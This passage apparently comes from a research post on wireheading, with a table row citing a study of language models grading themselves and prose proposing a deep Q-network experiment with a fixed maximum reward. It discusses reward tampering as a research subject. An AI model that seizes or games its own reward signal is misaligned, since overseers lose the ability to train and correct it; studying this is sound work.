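| *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* | Learned probabilities (REINFORCE) | Maintained, though the answer itself was free | Grades and accuracy | None; REINFORCE doesn't estimate them |

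None of these experiments measured action gaps or action frequencies under a free, constant maximum reward, and I know of no other experiment that did. The two that created such a reward used planners and did not report how often each action was taken. The one that used learned action values never reached a constant reward. For deep Q-networks, the nearest evidence is the pair of Freeway runs that collapsed to a score of zero and then changed their greedy actions less often, but their reward was stuck at the bottom of its range.

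The missing experiment would be fairly simple. A researcher could train a deep Q-network on an Atari game until it played well, then fix its reward at 1 and stop episodes from ending, so that every action earned the same return. Training would continue while the researcher recorded the network's value estimates, the gap between the top two actions, and how often it chose each action, including doing nothing. Comparing it with a copy whose weights were frozen would separate the effects of continued learning from the habits the network already had. Repeating the test with the actions in a different order would show whether the tie-breaking rule affected the results.
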